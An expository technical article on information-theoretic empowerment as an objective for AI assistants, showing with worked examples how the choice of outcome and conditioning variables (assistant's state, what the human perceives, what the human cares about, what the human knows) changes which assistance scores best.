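# Measuring human empowerment through what an AI assistant observes or what the human perceives

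## What empowerment measures and whose sensors it uses

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what that agent later senses. A person in an open field has more of it than a person in a locked cupboard, and a person whose every action has the same result has none. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a possible drive for animals and robots, which could try to keep their empowerment high when they had no particular task. Other researchers have since built assistants (robots, game characters, coding tools) that try to keep a human's empowerment high, hoping the assistants can be useful without working out what the human wants.

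Empowerment was originally something an agent computed for itself, using its own sensors. An assistant that computes a human's empowerment usually has only its own observations or what its simulator stores, which may differ from what the human can perceive and from what the human cares about.

### The loop and the measure

The definition starts from a loop in which the agent senses, acts, and senses again. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes this loop with three variables at each time step. S is the state of the agent's sensor, A is its action, and R is everything else, including the agent's body. The next R depends on the current R and the action, and each sensor reading depends only on R. An action can therefore affect a later reading only by changing R.

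They then treated the path from actions to later readings as a communication channel in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. The sender's message is a sequence of actions, and the received signal is a sensor reading some steps later. To say how good such a channel is, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Entropy, written H(S), is the average uncertainty about the reading before it arrives, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of the action reduces that uncertainty:

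$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action is known, so mutual information measures only the variation in the reading that depends on the action. If someone sets a switch by tossing a coin and a lamp follows the switch perfectly, the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. It is zero if the lamp flickers independently of the switch, no matter how much it flickers.

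Mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each message; a person who never touches the switch transmits nothing through it. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce. Empowerment over *n* steps is the capacity of the channel from *n* actions to the reading that follows them:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

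The number *n* is the horizon. The maximum is taken over probability distributions of whole action sequences, and in the standard version the agent fixes a sequence in advance and follows it without checking its sensors. The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to score a situation, not to predict what the agent will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that values standing where it could jump off a cliff but never jumps.

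When every action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable readings those sequences can produce. H(S | A) is zero in this case, so the mutual information equals H(S), which is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely.

For example, a robot on a tiled floor can step north, east, south or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports which tile it is on. On open floor, the five actions lead to five different tiles, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the robot can reach only three tiles, counting the one it is on, and its empowerment drops to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. To reach this figure, the robot must choose its actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely. If it chose the five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information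 would be only 1.37 bits. With a horizon of two steps on open floor, the 25 action sequences lead to 13 different tiles, so empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, shows the same calculation for a ten-by-ten maze with internal walls and a horizon of five steps. The values run from 3.46 bits in the most cramped position, with 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open one, with 46. When results are noisy, counting no longer works, and researchers compute the capacity with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

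Empowerment depends on which outcomes the sensor can distinguish. Suppose the robot's sensor reported the row but not the column. On the open floor, stepping east, stepping west and staying put would all give the same reading, and empowerment would fall from 2.32 bits to 1.58, even though the floor and the robot's motors had not changed.

### Why the original measure used the agent's own sensors

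Klyubin and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2005 paper by considering when two actions count as different. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if one looks only at which page is open at the end, but a different result if one includes what the reader sees and feels on the way. In their second example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. The patient never perceives the firing, directly or indirectly, and so never learns of this control. Klyubin and colleagues defined what an agent does solely in terms of what that agent perceives, which excludes influence that shows up only from a "god's eye view". They took the idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there.

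Their reasons were biological. Evolution gives feedback mostly through death, which is a sparse signal, so they looked for a quantity that an individual could follow within its own lifetime and that would make sense for any species. They thought sugar around a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all measured the individual's options. Players of the board game Othello had found a similar guide in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. A creature can follow such a guide only if it can work out the value from the information it has, which favors a measure that refers only to the creature's own sensors and actuators.

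Because empowerment includes the sensors, it can also be used to compare body designs. If an animal lives in permanent darkness and its eyes use energy, evolution towards higher empowerment will remove the eyes unless the animal can produce a flash of light. A measure of influence over the state of the whole world could not capture this difference in the eyes' usefulness, because the flash changes the world whether or not anyone sees it.

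*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) keeps to this position, counting the information an agent puts into its environment only to the extent that the agent itself can recapture it, as distinct from what other agents or an all-knowing observer would detect. In control engineering terms, Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as combining controllability (influence on the world) with observability (the ability to sense that influence).

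In practice, a sensor that takes in too much can also make the measure useless. If it records every action the agent has taken, every action sequence produces its own reading in every situation, and empowerment is the same everywhere. A very long horizon has a similar effect. Once the agent can reach all 100 cells of the maze from any starting point, each cell scores log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, and the score no longer distinguishes between cells. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful and too well informed to find any structure in the world, and they leave open the question of what level of resolution is right. The question matters for assistants because a simulator's state can easily include a log of the human's inputs.

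The formula does not require using the agent's sensors, however. The 2005 paper allows any function of the variables downstream of the actions to replace the momentary sensor reading. The variable chosen is the *outcome variable*, the later variable on which the calculation measures the effect of the actions. The calculation also uses a *conditioning variable*, the information about the present situation that it takes as known. The 2008 paper distinguishes an "objective" version, which starts from the true state of the world, from a "subjective" one, which starts from the agent's own sensory history. Using the agent's own perception for both variables was a choice based on what a creature needs in order to steer itself, and that reasoning does not automatically apply when the purpose is to help somebody else.

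### Why an assistant might maximise someone else's empowerment

The more common approach is for an assistant to infer the person's goal and then pursue it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), point out that this can fail when people do not act as the assistant's model of human behaviour predicts, or when the true goal is missing from its list of candidates. In their example, a robot operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals may guess B and leave the person stuck. A robot that uses the person's empowerment does not need to know where the person is going. It opens both B and C, because each adds a place that the person could reach. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

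Others doubt that there is a stable goal to find. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that people may act against their stated goals, not know their goals, or change them. It proposes that an assistant should resemble a good parent, who equips a child to make its own choices rather than prescribing the best outcome. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is that an AI system could be safe and useful without any beliefs about people's actual goals. Empowerment attracted Salge and Polani because a robot would not have to interpret rules in human language. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, for example, forbid robots to "harm" people, but even lawyers disagree about what harm is.

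Forms of assistance also differ in how much they leave the person to do. When heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person past them or clear a path, and Du and colleagues present their method as one that clears the path. Similarly, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

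These are good reasons to distrust goal inference but weaker reasons to trust empowerment. Du and colleagues found that goal inference worked better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. A state with many options may also not be one that anybody wants, and Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers few options. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, and they replace it with a measure based on the probabilities that a person would attain each of many possible goals.

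The most direct reply to that objection is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It concerns "effective empowerment", a variant of the original measure that uses the mutual information under the human's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. The theorem shows that, for a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and for a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. It assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all the states in the model, so that no feature of the world is likelier to matter to the person than another. This may be a fair way to express ignorance in a small grid where any square could be the destination. It is much harder to accept when the state contains hundreds of readings that no human would ever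 ask about, because choosing what goes into the state then involves many of the judgments about what matters to the person that were previously left to goal inference.

### Three variables in one house

Suppose a woman turns a heating dial with eight settings, and a home assistant manages the boiler. The assistant reads the temperature of the water leaving the boiler, which is different for each setting. Her empowerment measured over this temperature is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The temperature is part of the *assistant's state*, the variables that the assistant observes or reads from its simulator.

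She cannot sense the water, but she can tell whether the kitchen is cold, comfortable or hot. The dial can bring about all three, so her empowerment over this *perceived variable* is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. But she is turning the dial for her father's sake, so the *relevant variable* is whether his bedroom stays above 18 degrees, which she cannot feel from where she stands. This variable has two values, and if the dial can produce either of them, her empowerment over it is 1 bit. If the valve on the bedroom radiator then jams shut and leaves the room cold, this third figure falls to zero, while the first two can stay at 3 and 1.58 bits.

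The three quantities differ in more than their level of detail. Her empowerment over what she perceives can be larger than her empowerment over the assistant's state, because her senses may register effects of her actions that the assistant's state leaves out. For example, she may feel a draught from a window she has opened in a house where the assistant has no sensor for windows. If the perceived variable were always a coarser version of the assistant's state, her empowerment over it could never be the larger of the two, because merging outcomes cannot increase empowerment.

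Papers differ in which of these variables they use to define empowerment, often without mentioning the difference. Salge and Polani keep the original idea unchanged. They define human empowerment as the capacity from the human's actuators to the human's own sensors, and the robot acts to raise it. They accept that the robot must therefore model how the human perceives the world. Du and colleagues restate the 2005 measure with "final states" in place of sensor readings, and their assistant uses its own estimate of the value. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states explicitly that the human and robot share one joint state and have no separate observations.

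The meaning of "sensor" has changed. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), a sensor selects the components of the future state that an agent seeks to control, because an agent need not care about all of them. The word used to refer to the perceived variable, but here it refers to something close to the relevant variable. Polani also helped write the 2005 definition.

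The case for treating the choice of relevant variable separately from the choice of sensors is strongest when human and robot both observe the full state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study such a model in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose an interface that gives the human wide influence over features irrelevant to every goal on a given list, even when another interface would let the human attain any of those goals. Better sensors would not help, because the assistant would need to know which features matter to the person, which is knowledge that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

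## How the outcome variable changes which help looks best

An assistant uses empowerment to compare options, such as which door to unlock, and only the order of the scores affects what it does. If changing the outcome variable shifted every score equally, the choice of variable would hardly matter. A basic theorem of information theory limits how far each score can move when a less detailed variable replaces a more detailed one, but the order can still change.

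### What merging outcomes does to a score

Let S be the assistant's state after the person has acted, and let Z be a description that depends on the person's actions only through S. Z could be what the person sees, provided they see nothing that the assistant's state leaves out. The *data processing inequality* says that Z cannot carry more information about the actions A than S does:

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;S)$$

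Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by splitting the information that S and Z jointly carry about the actions in two ways:

$$I(A;S,Z) = I(A;S) + I(A;Z \mid S) = I(A;Z) + I(A;S \mid Z)$$

I(A;Z | S) is the information Z adds about the actions once S is known. It is zero here because Z depends on the actions only through S. The gap between the two scores is therefore I(A;S | Z), which is never negative and measures the information about the actions in the details of S that Z leaves out.

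The inequality holds for every pattern of behaviour, including the one that transmits the most information through Z. That pattern transmits at least as much through S, so empowerment over S is at least as large as empowerment over Z. Merging outcomes can therefore lower measured empowerment but cannot raise it.

Dropping details doesn't change measured empowerment when those details have nothing to do with the person's actions. For example, if a lamp flickers at random, a sensor that ignores the flicker still captures all of the person's influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, suggest more generally that a calculation can safely ignore anything the agent cannot influence. This is true in the deterministic worlds they study but can fail in worlds with randomness, as the staircase lamp example below shows.

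The inequality applies to each option separately, and the size of the loss can differ between options. If option A leads option B by one bit when the assistant counts every state, and merging states lowers A's empowerment by two bits but leaves B's unchanged, B ends up one bit ahead. Salge and colleagues similarly conclude that, for a single agent, which situation has the highest empowerment can depend on the agent's sensors as well as on how the world works.

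Some comparisons based on the assistant's state also hold for what the person perceives. If a person has zero empowerment over the assistant's state, they also have zero over anything that depends on their actions only through that state. If one option scores lower on the assistant's state than another scores on the perceived variable, it also scores lower on the perceived variable. A high score on a detailed state does not guarantee a high score on the perceived variable, because some or all of that empowerment may be lost when the person perceives different states as the same. A detailed state is therefore better for detecting that someone has lost all influence than for deciding which of two high-scoring options helps more.

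Bits are also a limited measure of usefulness. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017) compares channels by the best average payoff available to someone who makes decisions from their outputs. Scrambling or merging a channel's outputs never improves that payoff. But a channel can carry less information than another, however often the sender uses each input, and still allow a better payoff in some decision problem. This can happen even when the less informative channel is made by merging the *inputs* of the other. So an option with fewer bits may be more useful for a particular purpose, even when people agree on which outcomes to count.

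### Three options with three different winners

A small deterministic example shows the difference between the assistant's state, the perceived variable and the relevant variable. An elderly man lives in a flat with a home assistant that can connect one of three control panels. Each panel has eight buttons, and he has time to press only one. Anything the connected panel does not control stays as it is.

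- Panel A sets a ventilation fan to one of eight speeds. He can hear only whether the fan is quiet or loud, and he does not mind which.
- Panel B sets a lamp to one of four colours, with two buttons for each. He can tell all four apart, but he cares only whether the light is warm or cold, because cold light keeps him awake. Two of the colours are warm and two are cold.
- Panel C sends his monthly donation to one of four charities, again with two buttons for each. It matters to him which charity receives the money, but nothing he sees or hears afterwards depends on it.

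The assistant records the fan speed, the lamp colour and the charity. Everything the man perceives or cares about in this example is a function of that record, so the data processing inequality applies. Every button has exactly one result, so each score is log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes.

| Panel | Assistant's state | Perceived variable | Relevant variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fan | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
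| B: lamp | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |
| C: donation | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |

An assistant that counts its own states connects the fan, one that counts what the man perceives connects the lamp, and one that counts what he cares about connects the donation panel. All three have a perfect model of the flat and compute empowerment correctly, so their choices differ only because they treat different outcomes as the same.

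No entry in the two right-hand columns exceeds the entry for the assistant's state in the same row, as the theorem requires. No such rule holds between the perceived and relevant columns, because neither what people notice nor what they care about is a coarser description of the other. The fan has the larger perceived score, and the donation panel has the larger relevant score.

The perceived column excludes the man's memory of which button he pressed. Including it would give every panel 3 bits, just as a sensor that logs every action gives every situation the same score. For an assistant, "what the human perceives" therefore has to mean the results of an action, not the feeling of performing it.

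### Control that the man cannot notice or does not want

The fan scores highest when the outcome variable is the assistant's state because that score counts differences the man cannot hear. Of the fan's 3 bits, 2 come from distinguishing speeds that sound the same to him. The patient in Klyubin and colleagues' example, who can make a neuron fire without ever knowing it, has this kind of control. A more precise fan sensor makes the error worse. If the fan had 64 speeds and the panel 64 buttons, the score would rise to 6 bits, but the man would still hear only quiet or loud.

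Using the perceived variable removes those 2 bits but leaves 1 bit of credit for a difference he can hear but does not care about. This second kind of excess credit can grow as large as the first. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies, so a detailed world has many more states than a person has goals. Their example has seven two-way toggles that matter to nobody and four goals that somebody might have. A robot can make either the toggles or the goals respond to the person, who then acts for three steps.

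With the toggles enabled, the person can flip one of seven toggles or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals enabled, the person can reach one of four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment over histories is therefore more than 5 bits higher with the toggles, although the person can't reach any goal then. Adding toggles or steps widens the margin without limit.

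If the outcome variable records only the final state instead of the whole history, some outcomes merge here and both scores drop. At most three of the seven toggles can have changed, which leaves 64 possible boards, or 6 bits. The goals have five possible endings (four goals or none), or 2.32 bits. The useless toggles still score higher, so discarding the history doesn't correct the ranking. The order reverses only when the outcome variable records nothing but which goal the person has reached. The toggles then score zero and the goals keep their 2.32 bits.

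These cases were constructed, so they cannot show how common reversals are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. They compared empowerment with *goal revelation*, which measures how much the results reveal about which goal the person was pursuing. The two measures agreed on the single best state in only 57.8% of the environments, but most disagreements were small. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. This is somewhat reassuring for worlds in which every outcome matters to somebody, but it offers little reassurance for a simulator full of irrelevant detail, because the random environments were built without any.

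### Stakes that the man cannot see

Calculating empowerment from the perceived variable alone creates the opposite error at the donation panel. The man's perceived empowerment there is zero, the same as if the assistant had connected no panel. If the assistant could free some memory for a fifth lamp colour by cancelling his choice of charity, his score would rise from 2 bits to log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, even though he would have lost the decision that mattered most to him.

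One defence of the perceived variable is that people usually find out eventually. If each charity sends a different letter of thanks, the man can distinguish all four results once the letters arrive, and a horizon that extends past that date restores the 2 bits. A longer horizon doesn't help when the person never learns the result, because it concerns somebody far away or happens after their death.

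An assistant that maximises perceived empowerment would have a reason to produce such letters. Showing the man which charity received his money raises the donation panel's perceived score from 0 to 2 bits. But a display of the exact fan speed would raise the fan's score from 1 bit to 3, so the assistant would prefer to build the display. Feedback raises the score whether or not the person has any use for it.

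Zero may sometimes be the right value for control whose results stay hidden. Klyubin and colleagues had a point about the patient, who cannot use a power they do not know they have. Unlike the patient, the donor knows beforehand what each button does, and this knowledge enters the calculation separately from the outcome variable. Assigning zero to both because neither sees the result ignores this difference.

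With a measure based on goals instead of channel capacity, the problem becomes which goals to list. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can attain any one of *k* possible goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power. If the only goals listed are one for each of the eight fan speeds, the fan scores 3 bits and the donation panel scores zero. If the list has one goal for each charity instead, the donation panel scores 2 bits and the fan scores zero. Heitzig and Potham require that power not depend on the names of the goals, but this requirement doesn't determine which list to use. They warn that the choice of goals and the model's "level of granularity" could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models. A designer who used the first list would make the fan look helpful without making any mathematical error.

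### What the assistant's record leaves out

In the flat, the assistant recorded everything that mattered. If it misses something that matters, the data processing inequality no longer relates the person's empowerment to the assistant's estimate, and the assistant can underestimate the person's influence by any amount.

In a hypothetical example, a robot navigates by a floor map and records only where a woman is standing. It has to put down a heavy crate, either in front of her radio or across the entrance to an alcove. She has time to walk to one place. If she goes to the radio, she also has time to select any of eight stations. Otherwise, the radio stays on the same station.

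With the alcove blocked, she can reach the radio and four other places, so the robot sees five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. With the radio blocked, she can reach the same four places and three more inside the alcove, so the robot sees seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits, and it blocks the radio. But she can hear the radio stations, and the robot can't because it has no microphone. With the alcove blocked, she can distinguish 12 outcomes, four away from the radio and eight at it, for 3.58 bits. With the radio blocked, she can distinguish only the seven outcomes the robot sees, or 2.81 bits, so the robot chose the worse option by her measure.

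This mistake needs a different correction from the mistake in the fan example. An assistant that knew which fan speeds sound alike could merge them and get the right score. The robot can't determine the radio station by merging or weighting positions on a floor map, so it needs another sensor or a model from which it can infer the station, or it has to ask.

Leaving out something the person cannot influence can be just as damaging when chance is involved. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on only when the switches are in different positions. A woman sets the downstairs switch, and a neighbour sets the upstairs one by tossing a coin. If the assistant records only the lamp, it finds the lamp on half the time whatever she does and concludes she has zero bits of influence. If it also records the upstairs switch, which she does not control, it can work out exactly what she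 did and finds she has one bit. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same arithmetic to show that two variables can look independent until a third is known.

Some research already uses assistants that observe less than the person. In the grid world of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the simulated humans observe their goals, but an assistant that maximises a human's empowerment does not. This is deliberate, because the method's appeal is that it works without knowing the goals. However, the assistant's observations then don't include everything the human observes, so empowerment measured from them can't be assumed to be an upper limit on empowerment measured from the human's.

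### Labels, units and distance

Empowerment stays the same when the outcome variable is merely relabelled, with each old value matching exactly one new value and vice versa, because this leaves mutual information unchanged. By the data processing inequality, neither converting the old labels to the new ones nor converting them back can increase the information, so the two amounts must be equal. For continuous quantities, *Estimating Mutual Information* shows that the same holds for any smooth invertible change of scale, because the factors by which it stretches the probability densities cancel inside the logarithm.

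For countable outcomes, choosing an outcome variable therefore means only choosing which outcomes to merge. Two designers who merge the same outcomes will get the same empowerment even if one labels the results "warm" and "cold" and the other labels them 0 and 1.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does not have this property. Converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies every value by 100, so it multiplies the variance by 100², or 10,000. Some methods use the spread of the states a person can reach as a stand-in for empowerment that is easier to compute, and Du and colleagues' assistant uses a variance of this kind.

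When the state mixes different quantities, the choice of units can determine which option ranks higher. Suppose one option lets a person put a chair at either end of a two-metre track, and another lets them set a thermostat to 18 or 22 degrees. If they choose each end and each temperature half the time, the chair's position has a variance of 1 square metre and the temperature has a variance of 4 square degrees. An assistant that sums the variances of its state variables ranks the thermostat higher. If a programmer stores the chair's position in centimetres, its variance becomes 10,000 and the chair ranks higher. Empowerment is one bit for both options, whichever units are used.

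Dividing each variable by its typical spread would remove the units, but it would also give every variable equal weight. In a state with twelve joint angles and one room temperature, the joints together would then count twelve times as much as the temperature, only because the simulator stores each angle separately.

Even channel capacity can acquire a dependence on units through the noise that a designer adds. A continuous reading with no noise could carry unlimited information, so Shah and colleagues add random noise to the sensor's output, which keeps the capacity finite. For a single quantity with normally distributed signal and noise, the information is

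$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)$$

If both variances are 1 square metre, this gives half a bit. Converting both to square centimetres multiplies them by 10,000 and leaves the result unchanged. But if the designer converts the signal variance and leaves the noise variance at 1, the result is about 6.64 bits. The theorem about relabelling still holds, because this change amounts to installing a sensor a hundred times more precise. In a continuous world, the noise level determines which outcomes count as distinguishable, so setting it is part of choosing the outcome variable, even when it looks like a technical setting.

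Ignoring scale has a drawback that researchers first met in robots that teach themselves skills. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that mutual information takes no account of how far an agent travels. A robot can satisfy an objective based on it with small, distinguishable movements and never explore further. Likewise, a person's choice among eight cup positions a centimetre apart counts as 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight cities to live in.

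Rewarding ordinary distance instead brings back the problem of units. It also led Park and colleagues' simulated robot arm to ignore the object on the table, because the arm could cover plenty of distance by waving its gripper about. When they replaced ordinary distance with a learned one that is larger for changes that are hard for the robot to bring about, the robot began to move the object. The learned distance divides each change by its expected variability, which cancels the units. But it favors difficult changes, and a person may care much more about something easy to change, such as whether the light is on.

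Mutual information also doesn't measure whether an action produces the result the person wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. The working interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the intention. The other is cross-wired, so pursuing either goal delivers the opposite one 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both, but the person's success rate is 90% with the first interface and zero with the second. They credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing a version of this problem, in which shuffling the keys of an assistive device doesn't change the information that passes from a user's commands to the next state. A user who knew about the shuffle could compensate for it, but the score is the same for a user who doesn't know.

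## What the human knows when choosing an action

The conditioning variable in an empowerment calculation has to include what the user knows when choosing an action. Otherwise, the calculation can't distinguish a user who knows about the shuffled keys from one who doesn't.

An assistant often knows things the person doesn't, because it has a wiring diagram, a log file or a simulator's memory. If it computes the person's empowerment from its own knowledge, it may treat an outcome as under the person's control when the person could bring it about only by luck.

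### A door with two unmarked buttons

A woman stands in front of a door with two unmarked buttons, 0 and 1. One opens the door and the other locks it. The electrician tossed a coin to decide which was which and left no label. Let X be the result of the toss, A the button she presses, and Z the final state of the door, with 1 for open and 0 for locked. The door follows the rule

$$Z = A \oplus X$$

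where ⊕ stands for XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If X is 0, button 1 opens the door, and if X is 1, button 0 does. The staircase lamp followed the same rule, but there the assistant lacked the hidden bit. Here the assistant has the wiring diagram and the woman doesn't.

For the assistant, each value of X makes the two buttons lead to two different results. If she presses them equally often, then

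$$I(A;Z \mid X) = H(Z \mid X) - H(Z \mid A,X) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

For the woman, the door opens half the time whichever button she presses. Knowing A doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Z, so I(A;Z) is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for any pattern of pressing.

If the assistant printed labels for the buttons, her control would rise from 0 bits to 1, and her chance of getting the door into the state she wants would rise from 50% to 100%. The assistant's measure of her control is 1 bit with or without labels, so an assistant that maximises this measure has no reason to print them, and has a reason not to if printing takes any time or materials. It would prefer to add a third unmarked button that leaves the door ajar, even if the electrician again assigned the functions at random. Its measure would then rise to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, although her actual control would still be 0.

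It isn't enough for the assistant to model the woman as someone who can't see X, because I(A;Z | X) is 1 bit even when she presses at random. Anyone who knows X and sees the door can work out which button she pressed. Knowledge of X matters both when she chooses a button and when somebody infers her choice from the result. *Duality between channel capacity and rate distortion with two-sided state information* classifies channels by whether the sender, the receiver, both or neither know the channel's state. In this example the woman is the sender, and the assistant that computes the score stands in for the receiver.

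| Who knows X | Capacity | Her chance of getting the result she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 bits | 50% |
| Only the assistant | 1 bit | 50% |
| Only the woman | 1 bit | 100% |
| Both | 1 bit | 100% |

The case of an unlabelled door belongs in the second row, where the score is at its maximum but she succeeds no more than half the time.

The third row has a different difficulty. If she knows X and wants the door open half the time, she presses each button equally often whether the door ends up open or locked. Someone who doesn't know X would therefore find no information between button and door, although she gets what she wants every time. To get 1 bit, one has to treat her plans as the messages: "press whichever opens it" and "press whichever locks it". The sender then chooses a rule that assigns an action to each state, instead of choosing the action directly, an approach that *A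 Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* credits to Shannon.

### Context in the original measure

A robot computing its own empowerment is both sender and receiver, so the second and third rows don't arise. Klyubin and colleagues at first used a "context-free" measure, which doesn't distinguish between starting situations. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) spells out what this involves. One first averages the effect of each action over all the states *w* the world might be in, and then computes a single capacity from the result:

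$$p(s \mid a) = \sum_w p(s \mid a,w)\,p(w)$$

Averaging over the two possible wirings of the door gives zero.

In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues added a context K, a set of variables that the actions under consideration can't affect. They compute empowerment separately for each value of the context and then take the average:

$$\mathfrak{E}(K) = \sum_k p(k)\,\max_{p(a \mid k)} I(A;S \mid K=k)$$

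This can be interpreted as the capacity of a channel whose sender and receiver both know K. With X as the context, the value for the door is 1 bit. Adding a context never lowers the value, because an agent can always ignore what it knows.

If the outcome variable stays the same and the person knows nothing that the assistant's state leaves out, conditioning on that state can only overstate the person's control. The assistant could understate her control if she knows something it doesn't. For example, if one of the buttons has a scratch that the woman can feel but the assistant's camera misses, she may have 1 bit of control where the assistant finds none.

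Working out what someone knows is harder than listing what is in front of them. Klyubin and colleagues treat the full state of the world as the most informative context. The next best is the complete history of the agent's own actions and sensor readings, which limits what the agent could know. These histories quickly become too large to handle, so Klyubin and colleagues compress them into a "context automaton", a small machine with limited memory, and search for the one that increases empowerment the most over its value without context. A robot can do this using only its own data, but an assistant would need a record of what the woman has seen and some idea of what she remembers, since she may have forgotten X if she watched the electrician a month ago.

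Later papers disagree about what the original formula conditions on. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) writes it as the capacity from actions to a later state, given the current state. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) writes it without conditioning. If the wiring counts as part of the state, the first version gives the unlabelled door 1 bit and the second gives it zero.

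There is also a limit to how much control a label can add. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best blind controller could. In one example, the controller can either leave a binary digit alone or flip it, which is the XOR rule again. It can remove all the uncertainty if it knows the digit, but none if it acts blind. Uncertainty removed differs from empowerment, but the two are equal for the door. A label that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits about X and gives her 0.53 bits of control.

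### Responding to feedback

Without any label, the woman could press a button, watch the door, and press again. She learns X from the first result, so she can choose the door's final position with the second press. The standard measure doesn't capture this control because it fixes the sequence of actions in advance. If only the door's final position counts, two presses planned beforehand still give her 0 bits.

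Abel and colleagues use a definition that allows an agent to respond to what it observes. It replaces mutual information with *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations predict. Ordinary mutual information would also count influence from observations to actions. For example, if a pedestrian walks on green and stops on red, their steps and the traffic lights have high mutual information, even though the pedestrian doesn't affect the lights.

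Empowerment is then the largest directed information that any agent in a permitted set Λ can produce, where an agent is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action:

$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n})$$

For two presses at the unlabelled door, the first term is zero, because the first button alone gives no information about the first result. The second term is 1 bit, because both buttons and the first result together determine the second result.

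Abel and colleagues also generalise the definition to actions and observations from different stretches of time. They state that it reduces to the 2005 measure when Λ contains only fixed sequences, but their proof uses every observation, while their formula for the 2005 measure uses only the last. In the door example, a fixed pair of presses scores 0 bits if only the last observation counts. It scores 1 bit if both count, because whether the door changed between presses shows whether she pressed the same button twice, though she still can't choose where the door ends up.

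Feedback raises the score itself when the useful action depends on something the person sees along the way. Suppose the door has two control panels, each with an "open" and a "lock" button, and a light shows which panel is live. Pressing either button on the dead panel opens or locks the door with equal probability. Counting the light as part of the record, she has half a bit of control if she must choose a button before the light comes on and 1 bit if she can wait for it.

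Feedback alone doesn't solve the problem of hidden information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use directed information, but for a human who observes the full state. If that state includes the wiring, the human in the calculation can use it from the first press, even if the real woman has no label. An assistant could correct this by restricting Abel and colleagues' set Λ to rules that use only what the woman has seen. They note that similar restrictions, on an agent's actions, computation or memory, reduce its empowerment. The assistant would have to apply the same restriction when scoring the result, or the outcome in the second row of the table would recur.

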